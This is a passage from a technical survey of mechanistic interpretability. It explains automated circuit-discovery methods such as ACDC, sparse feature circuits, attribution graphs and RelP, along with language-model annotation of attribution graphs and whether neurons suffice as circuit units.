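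Circuits found by hand are an imperfect standard for judging automatic methods, though. Miller and colleagues examined tiny transformers compiled from known programs, where the correct circuit should be beyond dispute. One connection carried only information about token positions. It counts as part of the circuit if the test sets its activations to zero (zero ablation), but not if the test replaces them with activations from another prompt, because the positions stay the same. Three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly when judged by the second test, but only partially when judged by the first.

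Well-known circuits are also unreliable test cases for AI agents, because an agent may remember the circuit instead of discovering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows that GPT-5 could describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, including the correct numbers of two induction heads, although it credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research. New test cases therefore need to come from unpublished work.

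More work would help with several of the weaknesses. Researchers could try more templates, report how much the results vary across prompts, repeat the tests with other ablations and study the MLP layers that Wang and colleagues did not examine. Having a second team try to disprove the first team's explanation would be a good way to catch explanations that are plausible but wrong.

Even a larger team could not practically inspect a hundred billion pairs, and the number of possible backup combinations grows even faster than the number of pairs. Automatic search can narrow down the candidates, but the researcher still has to choose which ablation matches the question, because that depends on what they want to explain. Behaviours without a known algorithm are harder still, because even with more people or a faster search, researchers would not know in advance what a correct explanation should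 look like.

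## How do automatic methods find a circuit?

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes three steps for finding a circuit by hand. The researcher first picks a behaviour, prompts that show it and a number that measures it. The researcher then chooses the units to study, such as attention heads or single neurons, and finally patches units and connections repeatedly until only the necessary ones remain. Automatic methods do the patching, but the researcher still chooses the behaviour, the measure and the units.

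### Removing edges one at a time

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), treats the model as a graph G. Its nodes are usually heads and MLP layers, and its edges are the connections between them. ACDC also needs a second set of prompts that don't show the behaviour, which supply the replacement values. It starts with H, a copy of the whole graph, and works backwards from the output:

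1. Take the next node, beginning with the output.
2. For each edge into that node, replace what the edge carries with its value on the matching prompt from the second set.
3. If H's predictions move away from the model's by less than a threshold τ, delete the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat until no nodes are left.

The test in step 3 uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of predictions:

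D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Suppose an output node has edges from an MLP layer and from two heads, A and B, that both supply the right name, and let the threshold τ be 0.05. Removing the MLP edge raises the divergence from 0 to 0.01, so ACDC deletes it. Removing A's edge raises it only to 0.02, because B still supplies the name, so ACDC deletes that edge too. Removing B's edge then raises it to 0.60, so ACDC keeps it. Had ACDC tried B before A, it would have kept A instead. The resulting circuit works, but it doesn't show that the model has a second head that can supply the name. Conmy and colleagues report one real case in which the order affected the outcome.

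"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tested ACDC on circuits that other researchers had already found by hand. In one task, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which were in the circuit found by hand, and it found all five types of component. It beat two other methods on three of five tasks. One uses gradient descent to learn which components to switch off, and the other ranks attention heads by an importance score.

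ACDC did worse on the negative name movers in the indirect-object circuit. When scored on logit difference, it missed them completely, because removing a head that lowers the logit of "Mary" improves the score. When scored on the divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, which also kept many other edges. On two toy transformers compiled from known programs, ACDC found the circuit perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did poorly when it used activations from other inputs. ACDC therefore removes much of the labour, but the researcher must still choose how to ablate, a choice that also affected Wang and colleagues' results.

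It is also slow, because every edge needs its own run over the prompts. That is manageable for 32,000 edges but infeasible for the hundred billion pairs of neurons in an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Ranking latents by their estimated effect

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, replace most of these runs with gradients, which makes it practical to use sparse autoencoder latents as the units. They trained autoencoders on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer of Pythia-70M. In the notation used earlier, each activation vector becomes

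x = W_d · f + b_d + ε

where ε is the reconstruction error. Because ε restores whatever the dictionary misses, the model's output doesn't change. Marks and colleagues treat each ε as a node alongside the latents, so the method can report that part of a behaviour runs through something the dictionary hasn't captured. The errors made up 1 to 15 percent of the variance.

"Sparse Feature Circuits" studies verb agreement with pairs of prompts such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and measures the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". For every node, it estimates how much this difference would change if the node took its value from the other prompt. The simplest estimate multiplies the gradient by the change in the node's activation, and takes two forward passes and one backward pass to compute for all nodes.

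This estimate can fail badly where the model's response has levelled off. In an example from an earlier section, losing a lead of 4.6 would reduce a head's attention weight by 0.49, but the gradient predicted a fall of only 0.05. Marks and colleagues therefore use integrated gradients, which average the gradient over ten points between the two activations. In that example, the ten gradients average about 0.12, so the estimated fall is 0.12 × 4.6, or about 0.55, which is much closer. This method requires more backward passes. In Pythia-70M, the simple estimate was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers.

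The algorithm keeps the nodes whose average effect exceeds one threshold, then estimates the effects of the edges between them in a similar way and applies a second threshold. To test the resulting circuit C, Marks and colleagues set everything outside it to average values and compute

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the measured behaviour, M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node averaged. If M scores 3, ∅ scores 0.5 and the circuit scores 2.5, faithfulness is 0.8.

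On four kinds of verb agreement, fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, but it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. This comparison gives the latents an advantage, because a single error node can carry as much information as a whole vector. Performance fell sharply when the researchers removed the error nodes from the residual stream. They left the first two layers out of the test, because units there tend to respond to specific words that may not recur in new sentences.

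A circuit small enough to read explained much less of the model's behavior. Marks and colleagues annotated a circuit of 86 nodes for sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like". Some latents detect whether the main subject is singular or plural and promote matching verbs. Others detect the end of the inserted clause and carry the subject's number to that point. This account of the grammar is sensible, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

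### Removing gender from a classifier

A stronger test is whether a person can use the circuit to fix something. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors' biographies from nurses'. In the training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so the labels matched gender as well as profession, and the classifier mostly learned gender.

Their method, SHIFT, found a circuit of 67 latents that influenced the classifier's answers. A researcher read the passages that activated each latent and the tokens it affected, judged 55 of the latents irrelevant to the profession, and set those to zero. The table gives accuracy on a balanced set that also contained female professors and male nurses, where the goal for gender is 50 percent, or chance.

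| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Profession, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 latents chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

After retraining on only the original biased data, the classifier nearly matched one trained on balanced data. Choosing latents by reading them also worked better for the worst-served group than choosing them by their measured effect on gender. This is one of the best practical results for sparse autoencoders, although gender is an easy bias to recognise and the model is tiny. It supports the choice of latents more than the connections between them, because SHIFT removes nodes without using the edges.

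Marks and colleagues also ran the search without choosing a behaviour first. They clustered pieces of text by the model's activations and gradients, and produced circuits for thousands of clusters. One cluster contained places where the model predicts "to". Its circuit had one latent for verbs that take an infinitive, as in "want to", and another that fires on the objects of verbs and prepositions, so two mechanisms produced what looked like one behaviour. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a good way to check thousands of such circuits.

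### Attribution graphs

The attribution graphs in Neuronpedia's viewer follow the method of *Circuit Tracing*. This method replaces the MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder and adds back the transcoder's errors, so that the resulting model gives exactly the original model's output on the prompt being studied. It also freezes each head's attention weights and the divisors that rescale the residual stream at their values from the original run.

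With those frozen, a latent's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which are active latents, token embeddings and error nodes. The edge from a source latent s to a target latent t has the weight

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_ℓ ( d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ · e_t )

Here a_s is the source's activation, d_s,ℓ is the vector the source writes at layer ℓ, and e_t is the target's encoder row. The sum runs from the source's layer to the one just before the target's. The matrix J_ℓ describes how a vector written at layer ℓ reaches the target through the residual stream and the frozen heads. All the edges into a latent sum to its value before the activation threshold.

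Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. At the token "Dallas", a latent for the city has activation 2 and decoder vectors (0.5, 0) at one layer and (0.3, 0.4) at the next. A later latent for Texas has the encoder row (1, 0.5). Both latents are at the same token, so if we ignore routes through attention, J leaves the decoder vectors unchanged. Each decoder vector's dot product with the encoder row is 0.5, so the edge weight is 2 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 2. If the Texas latent were at the last token instead, and a head copied both vectors there, scaled only by its attention weight of 0.6, the edge weight would be 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

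Here is a small graph for the whole prompt. Each name stands for a group of similar latents, and the weights are invented.

| From | To | Edge weight |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas | Texas | 2 |
| "capital" | say a capital | 2 |
| Texas | say Austin | 3 |
| say a capital | say Austin | 2 |
| Dallas | say Austin | 1 |
| say Austin | logit of "Austin" | 4 |
| error node | logit of "Austin" | 1 |

Real graphs can have millions of edges, so the method has to find the paths that matter. It takes the size of each edge, divides it by the total coming into its target, and multiplies these shares along every path. The path from Dallas through Texas gets 1 × 3/6 × 4/5 = 0.4, while the shortcut from Dallas straight to "say Austin" gets 1/6 × 4/5, or 0.13. If A is the matrix of shares, the influence of every node on every other is

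B = A + A² + A³ + …

where A² covers paths of two edges, A³ paths of three, and so on. Removing the nodes with little influence on the output typically cuts their number by a factor of ten, and the share of the behaviour explained by about 20 percent.

The graph implies that the Texas latents determine which state's capital the later latents promote. A companion paper by Lindsey and colleagues, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), tested this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the same kind of swap described earlier for Gemma 2 2B. It replaced the Texas latents with California latents from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". The result doesn't exclude the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, because a strong enough change to the state latents could override it.

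Arithmetic gives a more mixed result. For "36+59=", the graph in *Circuit Tracing* has one set of paths for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made Haiku answer 98, which fits the size staying the same while the last digit came from 9+9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the latents for 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91.

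Across many prompts, a latent's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the real model. One layer after a disturbance, its effects in the substitute and the real model were also similar, but the differences grew quickly over further layers. The tests on individual graphs are fairly lenient because the researchers usually changed whole groups of latents, checked whether the effect went in the right direction, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

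### Where the graphs fail

Because attention is frozen, the graph can't show why a head attends where it does. *Circuit Tracing* gives the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer back to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that the head attended there because the word before it was "Aunt". Earlier methods could show this.

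The same gap hides more interesting reasoning. When Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph attributes the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. The researchers found three latents by hand that mark the correct option and confirmed that they mattered, but could only guess how the heads used them. Their interventions also kept attention frozen, so they couldn't reveal effects on attention either. The newer graphs described in an earlier section, which include a sparse replacement for attention, are meant to fill this gap.

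Graphs fail to explain some prompts for other reasons. A request for malware in scrambled spelling produced a graph with almost nothing but error nodes at the scrambled words, so nobody could trace why the model refused. The graph also shows only active latents, although an answer can depend on a latent being inactive. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" latents that familiar names suppress. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

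According to a summary of *Circuit Tracing* on the website Knowledge Atlas, the method gave the researchers satisfying insight on only about 25 percent of prompts. The researchers also say they chose case studies in which attention wasn't central. The published graphs therefore show what the method can do on a good prompt, and people who try their own prompts should expect worse results. Since May 2025, outsiders have been able to try the method on open models with the tools in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025).

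### Does the same circuit recur?

Even a correct graph covers only one prompt. *Circuit Tracing* looked for a "say *during*" latent by collecting twelve prompts that Haiku completes with that word, but no latent was active on all twelve.

Li and Subramani measured this problem in models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit and kept the top 10 percent as that example's circuit. The task's circuit is the set of units that appear in at least half of these example circuits.

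Consistency is the share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit, averaged over examples. If three examples have the circuits {A, B, C}, {A, B, D} and {A, E, F}, the task's circuit is {A, B}. It covers two thirds of each of the first two circuits and one third of the last, so consistency is 56 percent.

Specificity is the number of percentage points of accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss when each of the other five tasks' circuits is set to zero instead. A difference near zero means that the other tasks' circuits do about as much damage on average as the task's own.

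They scored units in two ways. EAP-IG averages gradients between two prompts, much as Marks and colleagues do, while RelP uses a modified backward pass.

| Units | Scoring method | Consistency (median) | Specificity gap (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP layers | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
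| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components appeared in all six tasks' circuits, of which 14 were MLP layers and three were attention heads. One of the heads mostly attended to the start of the text, which heads often do when there is no useful information to move. Few neurons recurred, but ablating those that did usually hurt task performance far more than ablating the same number of random neurons.

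Li and Subramani tested sparse autoencoder latents only in Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope dictionaries. The latents' main advantage over neurons was smaller circuits, with about 226 units in a typical task circuit compared with 2,242 neurons. Average consistency was 17.3 percent for latents and 9.4 percent for neurons, but most of that difference came from addition. Specificity was about the same. A dictionary four times as large didn't improve consistency on the three tasks where they tried it.

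A task circuit can miss the latents that determine the answer in each example. On the indirect-object task, ablating the 256 latents shared by at least half of the examples left Gemma's accuracy at 100 percent. Ablating each example's own top latents cut the probability of the right name by a factor of at least 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that select the name differ between examples.

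These findings hold when the ablation uses average values instead of zeros. The study didn't cover larger models or tasks that require long answers, so the findings may not hold there. Near-zero results on Boolean logic mean little where a model was already barely better than guessing.

### Is a circuit the mechanism of a behaviour?

A circuit of heads and MLP layers can pass the usual test, in which removing it destroys the behaviour, and still consist mostly of components the model uses for many tasks. Removing the components that read the prompt, for example, would also make a model fail at addition. Calling a circuit "the addition mechanism" therefore requires showing that removing it hurts addition more than it hurts other tasks. For most of the circuits of this kind that Li and Subramani tested, removal did not hurt the target task more than other tasks.

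It is unclear whether examples that use different neurons or latents also use different mechanisms. Li and Subramani count two examples as sharing a unit only if both use that exact unit. *Circuit Tracing* found a latent for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, and others for numbers that end in 7 and 8, all of which feed latents for sums ending in 5. Li and Subramani's measure would count a prompt that uses the 6 and 9 latent and a prompt that uses the 7 and 8 latents as inconsistent, though most people would say that the model adds in the same way both times. Low consistency therefore rules out a fixed list of units as the mechanism, but the mechanism could still be a fixed pattern of roles that different units fill. Testing this requires grouping units by role, which researchers have mostly done by hand.

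The differences between scoring methods are harder to explain away. For the same task, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP layers had an average overlap of only 0.23, where 1 means identical and 0 means nothing in common. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. Which components ended up in a circuit therefore depended more on the scoring method than on the task.

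## Can language models read the circuits that are found?

An attribution graph starts as hundreds of numbered latents joined by weighted arrows. To turn it into a readable chain such as "Dallas, so Texas, so Austin", a researcher prunes the graph to its most influential nodes, reads the passages that activate each one, groups nodes that seem to play the same role into supernodes, and names the groups. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, cite *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* for an estimate of one to two hours per graph. Birardi (2025), in *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, quotes about two hours for an experienced researcher.

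Explanations leave out most of a graph's nodes. In 15 graphs annotated for *circuit-tracer*, people grouped an average of 34 latents per graph into about seven supernodes. Patel and colleagues' pruned versions of the same graphs had about 585 latents each.

Three projects have tried to automate the grouping and naming. They differ mainly in whether the program uses each node's responses to new prompts, its gradients, or a language model's description of it.

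### Grouping latents by their response to test prompts

Birardi's method, probe prompting, came out in November 2025. A language model reads the original prompt, proposes the concepts involved and writes a handful of test prompts about them. For "The capital of the state containing Wilmington is", the test prompts include "The capital city of Delaware is Dover" and "A state in the United States is Delaware". The program records each latent's activation on every token and calculates how concentrated it is:

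sparsity = (peak − mean) / peak

A latent with activations of 0, 0, 8 and 0 on four tokens has a sparsity of 0.75, and one with 5, 6, 8 and 5 has a sparsity of 0.25. Fixed rules then give each latent one of four roles. In simplified form, they are:

| Role | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single word | Peaks on the same word in at least 80% of test prompts | "iPhone" |
| Concept | Peaks on several related words | "Edward", "Hopper" and part of "Nighthawks" |
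| Relationship | Median sparsity below 0.45 | Active across whole sentences about states and capitals |
| Output | At least half of its peaks are on words like "is", in layer 7 or later | Fires on "is" just before the answer |

The program names a latent after the word on which its activation peaks. For an output latent, it looks for the nearest content word within seven tokens. These rules are easy to inspect, but they depend on a list of English function words. The method produced no usable groups for a French prompt until Birardi added French function words.

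Test prompts can correct a bad label. Neuronpedia's automatic description of one latent was "AssemblyCulture", but probe prompting linked it to Texas. The passage that activated it most strongly was a Texas government document.

The original evidence for the groups was weak. On a graph about Michael Jordan's sport, latents grouped by the rules peaked on the same token more consistently than latents grouped by the cosine similarity of their activations (0.425 against 0.183). But the rules sort latents largely by where they peak, which favors them on this measure.

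A revised version from June 2026 adds a much better test. The test switches off the latents from one prompt's graph, amplifies chosen supernodes from another's, and checks whether the second prompt's answer appears in the continuation. Over all 2,450 ordered pairs of US states, amplifying the supernodes for the new state and its capital produced the new capital 43.6 percent of the time. Amplifying matched random latents did so less than 1 percent of the time, even after a search for the best strength. Also amplifying the supernodes for the new city lowered the success rate to 31.5 percent, perhaps because those latents represent what the model reads rather than what it should say. Success rates varied by subject, from 66.7 percent for book authors to 6.7 percent for painters' first names.

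Birardi also compared the automatic groups with groups made by a person. The target was always the Dallas prompt, and the starting point was each of the other 49 states in turn.

| Latents amplified | States switched to "Austin" | Success rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic supernodes | 40 of 49 | 30.1% |
| Human supernodes | 38 of 49 | 26.2% |
| The 100 most influential latents | 6 of 49 | 12.2% |
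| Human supernodes with shuffled labels | 0 of 49 | 0% |

The middle column exaggerates the advantage of supernodes, because the supernode conditions got seven attempts per state, with different combinations of groups, while the most influential latents got one. The last column is fairer, and supernodes still do much better there. The result for shuffled labels is also informative, because the program used the labels to choose which latents to amplify. However, the person's selection amplified an average of only four latents per attempt, compared with 97 for the automatic one.

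### Grouping neurons by what they read and promote

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that the passages that activate a unit show only its immediate context. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, they found that the eight preceding tokens explained an MLP neuron's activation well only in the first three layers. They therefore describe each neuron with two lists of attributions for every prompt. One estimates how much each input token contributed to the neuron's activation, and the other how much the neuron contributed to the logit of each likely next token.

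Two neurons belong together if both lists match. Let a be the cosine similarity of their input lists on one prompt and c that of their output lists, with negative values set to zero. The similarity of the two neurons is

S = average over prompts of 2ac / (a + c)

Suppose two neurons both respond to "Dallas", with a = 0.9. If both also promote "Austin", with c = 0.6, then S = 0.72. If one promotes "Austin" and the other suppresses it, c is zero and so is S. Without this rule, a cluster could contain neurons whose effects cancel, and intervening on it would seem to do nothing. With 64 clusters, almost no pairs within a cluster had opposite effects on every candidate token, compared with 10 to 23 percent of pairs for three standard clustering methods.

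ADAG then extends the explainer and simulator from single neurons to clusters. One explainer describes which inputs drive the cluster, and another describes which outputs the cluster promotes. Scoring works as it does for single neurons, except that the simulator predicts attributions instead of activations. ADAG writes up to 20 candidate descriptions, keeps the best of each kind, and has another language model condense the two into a short label.

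On eight groups that people had assembled for the Dallas question, the automatic descriptions of inputs scored about the same as an expert's (0.774 versus the expert's 0.779). The automatic descriptions of outputs scored higher than the expert's (0.812 versus 0.648), but part of that lead may come from choosing the best of 20 candidates by the same score used in the comparison.

The interventions are more convincing because both results fit the labels. Llama normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5 percent. Setting the cluster "Dallas Texas" to zero lowered this to 52.7 percent and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1 percent. Setting "capital city first token" to zero made the model answer "Texas" with 93.4 percent probability, as if it had identified the state but not its capital.

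Other labels are less stable. The appendix labels cluster 8 "not[factual city answers]" in one table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in another. The condensing model may have seen different information each time, but a reader would draw quite different conclusions from the two labels.

### Giving the descriptions to a language model

Patel and colleagues (August 2026) asked how well the simplest approach would work. GPT-5 mini describes each latent from five activating passages and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions in three stages:

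1. It groups and names the 50 most influential latents, leaving out any that seem irrelevant.
2. It assigns the remaining latents in batches of 50, and rarely creates a new group.
3. It merges equivalent groups, drops irrelevant ones and moves misplaced latents.

The language model that annotates the graph is instructed to keep latents for "Texas" apart from latents that make the studied model output "Texas", and to discard groups that are based on grammar. A heavily pruned graph costs about 5 cents to annotate, and one with 585 latents costs about 60 cents. The method doesn't use the arrows in the graph, or each latent's layer and position in the prompt.

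Patel and colleagues used two tests to compare the results with the 15 human-annotated graphs. In the first, a language model reads a supernode's description and picks which one of ten latent descriptions belongs to that supernode. In the second, it picks the five passages out of ten that activate the supernode's latents.

| Supernodes | Picking the latent | Picking the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
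| Automatic, 50 most influential latents | 80.8% | 81.7% |
| Automatic, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The automatic groups' lead in the first test is unsurprising, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing descriptions of this kind. People may have grouped latents for reasons that don't appear in a short description, such as where the latents sit in the graph. On the passages, which are closer to the latents' behaviour, people and the program did about equally well.

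A harder task was to find the intermediate step in 100 questions about capitals, half involving US states and half other countries. The pipeline produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two of the other three, the relevant latents were in the graph but the program failed to group them. In the third, either pruning had removed them or the graph never contained them, so no annotator could have found them. Suppressing the intermediate supernodes made the correct answer less likely and doubling them made it more likely, including on questions the model originally got wrong.

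However, GPT-5 mini was also given the question and the model's likely answers, and it surely learned in training that Dallas is in Texas. It was instructed to take group names from the descriptions, but it could still use the expected step to pick out the right latents. A good control would pair the Dallas question with descriptions from the graph for Munich. If a "Texas" group still appeared, the name would be coming from what GPT-5 mini learned in training.

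### Screening a thousand graphs

Annotating a graph costs only a few cents, so researchers can look for circuits without choosing a behaviour first. Patel and colleagues spent roughly $50 annotating graphs for 1,000 unfinished passages from Wikipedia. The same work would have taken people 1,000 to 2,000 hours. GPT-5.4 then rated each graph on criteria such as hidden intermediate concepts and unexpected mechanisms. The researchers reviewed the ten graphs it selected and found two interesting.

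One prompt was "Soon after leaving the city, the highway begins to follow the North", which Gemma 2 2B continues with "Fork". The graph contained supernodes for rivers, although the prompt doesn't mention water, and a longer continuation included "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the model was planning ahead, but it may instead have recognised "the North" as the start of a river's name. The other prompt was about an Academy Award, and its graph had separate supernodes for several award categories, which suggests that the model processed the categories in parallel.

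The search found only two interesting graphs out of 1,000, but it used very little human time. How many the judge missed is unclear, and could be estimated by reviewing a random sample of the 990 graphs it rejected.

### Sensible groups that explain nothing

Supernodes can be coherent and score well without explaining how a model does addition. Patel and colleagues ran their pipeline on about 200 addition problems and had a language model classify the names of all 1,885 resulting supernodes. About 65 percent referred to visible tokens, such as a particular digit or the plus sign, and another 29 percent to producing a number. Only 12 names described an arithmetic mechanism, although earlier work had found separate paths for the last digit of a sum and for its approximate size. Yet on a sample of 20 of these graphs, the supernodes scored 87 percent at picking the latent and 70 percent at picking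 the passages.

A supernode can also match a person's grouping exactly and still be wrong. The latent mentioned earlier that identifies places in Italy has the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". In a graph for a question about Rome, an annotator who trusted that label would probably leave the latent out, and so would a language model, so both would miss the step through Italy. Agreement is good evidence only if the two annotators worked from different information, for example if one read the labels and the other ran new prompts.

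*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* raises further problems with using human explanations as the standard. Its automated system seemed competitive with experts on six published circuits, but the experts' explanations can be subjective or incomplete. GPT-5 could also describe the indirect-object circuit from memory, and it may be able to do the same for the Dallas example, which all three projects use. The paper proposes testing whether components are functionally interchangeable, which requires no human explanation. If two heads have the same role, exchanging them should change little.

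### Ten labels in a chain

An explanation of a circuit depends on many labels at once. If each label is right with probability 0.9 and the errors are independent, the probability that all of them are right falls quickly:

| Labels in the chain | All correct |
|---|---|
| 3 | 73% |
| 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 35% |
| 20 | 12% |

Each label would have to be right about 99 percent of the time for all ten labels in a chain to be right 90 percent of the time. Success on a short chain such as Dallas, Texas and Austin is therefore weak evidence of success on longer ones.

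Supernodes can help, because one bad label matters less within a group. Suppose each supernode contains five latents, and its name is right whenever at least three of the five labels are right. If the labels' errors are independent, each name is right 99.1 percent of the time, and all the names in a chain of ten supernodes are right about 92 percent of the time.

But labels from one pipeline don't fail independently. If the explainer is given only the strongest activations, it may mislabel all five latents in the same way, making the majority wrong. If the five labels are always right or wrong together, the chance of reading the whole chain of ten correctly falls back to 35 percent. Running the same explainer again wouldn't reveal these shared errors.

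### Interventions that catch a wrong label

In ADAG's most practical example, Arora and colleagues used interventions to study a prompt in which a user in a hurry asks about leftover pills. Llama sometimes responds with dangerous advice. They traced graphs for about 150 variants of the prompt, grouped the neurons into 20 clusters, and changed one cluster at a time on the original prompt. Without changes, 28 percent of the answers were harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers for five of the clusters, based on 50 answers per setting.

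| Label | Cluster set to zero | Cluster doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |
| urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |

"Pills safety redirect" passes the test, since removing it made harmful answers much more common. Removing "medication safety deflection" should have had the same effect, but it eliminated harmful answers. Removing "unsafe pill advice framing" should have made the model safer, but it doubled the share of harmful answers. The prompt variants would not have exposed either problem, because across them harmful answers were less common when more attribution went to "medication safety deflection" and slightly more common when more went to "unsafe pill advice framing", as the labels suggest.

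Setting a whole cluster to zero is crude and may disrupt other things the neurons do. Arora and colleagues think the cluster labeled "urgent medication reminders" is mainly responsible for following instructions in general, which isn't in the label. Even so, a developer who used these labels to decide what to suppress would have made the model more dangerous in one case.

Replacing one supernode with another, as in the earlier Texas swaps, is a stricter test than switching one off. In one of Birardi's swaps, amplifying the "company" supernodes for Oculus should have made the model name the company's founder, Palmer Luckey, but it named a product, the Rift. Birardi attributes this to the supernodes representing the product rather than the company. Switching them off would only have removed the original answer, and the label would have looked correct.

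As with tests of single units, the researcher should write down the expected result before running the test, then compare the effect with the effects of random groups of the same size and of the same groups with shuffled labels.

The researcher has to test each link in a long chain, because changes in the final answer can't show which label is wrong. For example, the researcher can replace the "Dallas" supernode with one for Oakland and check that the "Texas" supernode turns off and a "California" one turns on. Attention has to be free to change during the test. A chain of ten supernodes has nine links, which is a reasonable number to test for the two graphs in a thousand that seem worth explaining.

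## Do circuits need sparse autoencoders, or will neurons do?

Two of the three projects in the previous section grouped transcoder latents, while *ADAG* grouped the model's own MLP neurons. *ADAG* had much less trouble than the usual argument for sparse autoencoders implies. According to that argument, if neurons are polysemantic, a behaviour should depend on too many of them to trace.

That argument conflates how many neurons a behaviour depends on with whether a person can say what each one does. A behaviour could depend on only 200 neurons that nobody can describe, or on 50,000 that are all readable. Research from 2026 addresses both properties, and so far the evidence that some behaviours need few neurons is stronger than the evidence that the neurons are readable.

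### Two places to measure an MLP layer

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted the neurons that Llama 3.1 8B needs for subject-verb agreement. They used the paired prompts from *Sparse Feature Circuits* and measured the logit difference between the right and wrong verb forms. For each of four sentence types, they ranked units by attribution on 300 pairs, kept the top ones as the circuit, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

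The test sets units outside the circuit to their average activations and computes faithfulness as in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. It then does the reverse, keeping everything except the circuit:

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, M is the whole model, C is the circuit, and ∅ is the model with every unit of the chosen kind set to its average value. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

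The result depends heavily on where in the MLP layer one looks. Each of Llama's MLP layers has 14,336 neurons, and an output projection turns their activations into a vector of 4,096 numbers for the residual stream. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons between latents and neurons treated the coordinates of that output vector as the neurons. Marks and colleagues probably did the same when they found that about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half of the behaviour.

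Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 and its output column is (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, 0.5). It adds (2, −2, 2, 2) to the residual stream. A circuit made of neurons can keep this contribution with one unit, but a circuit made of output coordinates needs all four, and each coordinate also includes what the other neurons added. In Llama, the column has 4,096 entries.

The nonlinearity also encourages features to align with neurons during training, but not with output coordinates. When Arora and colleagues ranked units with integrated gradients, circuits made of neurons were about 100 times smaller than equally faithful circuits made of output coordinates. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of latents from the Llama Scope sparse autoencoders.

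### How RelP assigns credit

A better attribution method, RelP (relevance patching), closed the remaining gap. It replaces every nonlinear step in the model with a linear one that gives the same result on the current prompt. It then multiplies each neuron's activation, or the difference in its activation between two prompts, by the gradient in this simplified model. The simplified model is used only for attribution, and the circuits are still tested on the original model.

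Llama uses gated MLP layers. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) gives the equation:

MLP(h) = W_down · ( σ(W_gate · h) ⊙ (W_up · h) )

The symbol ⊙ means that matching entries are multiplied. Each neuron therefore has two input rows. One row produces a number g and the other a number u, and the neuron's activation is

a = SiLU(g) · u, where SiLU(g) = g · s(g)

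The function s is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. RelP freezes s(g) at its current value, so SiLU becomes multiplication by a constant.

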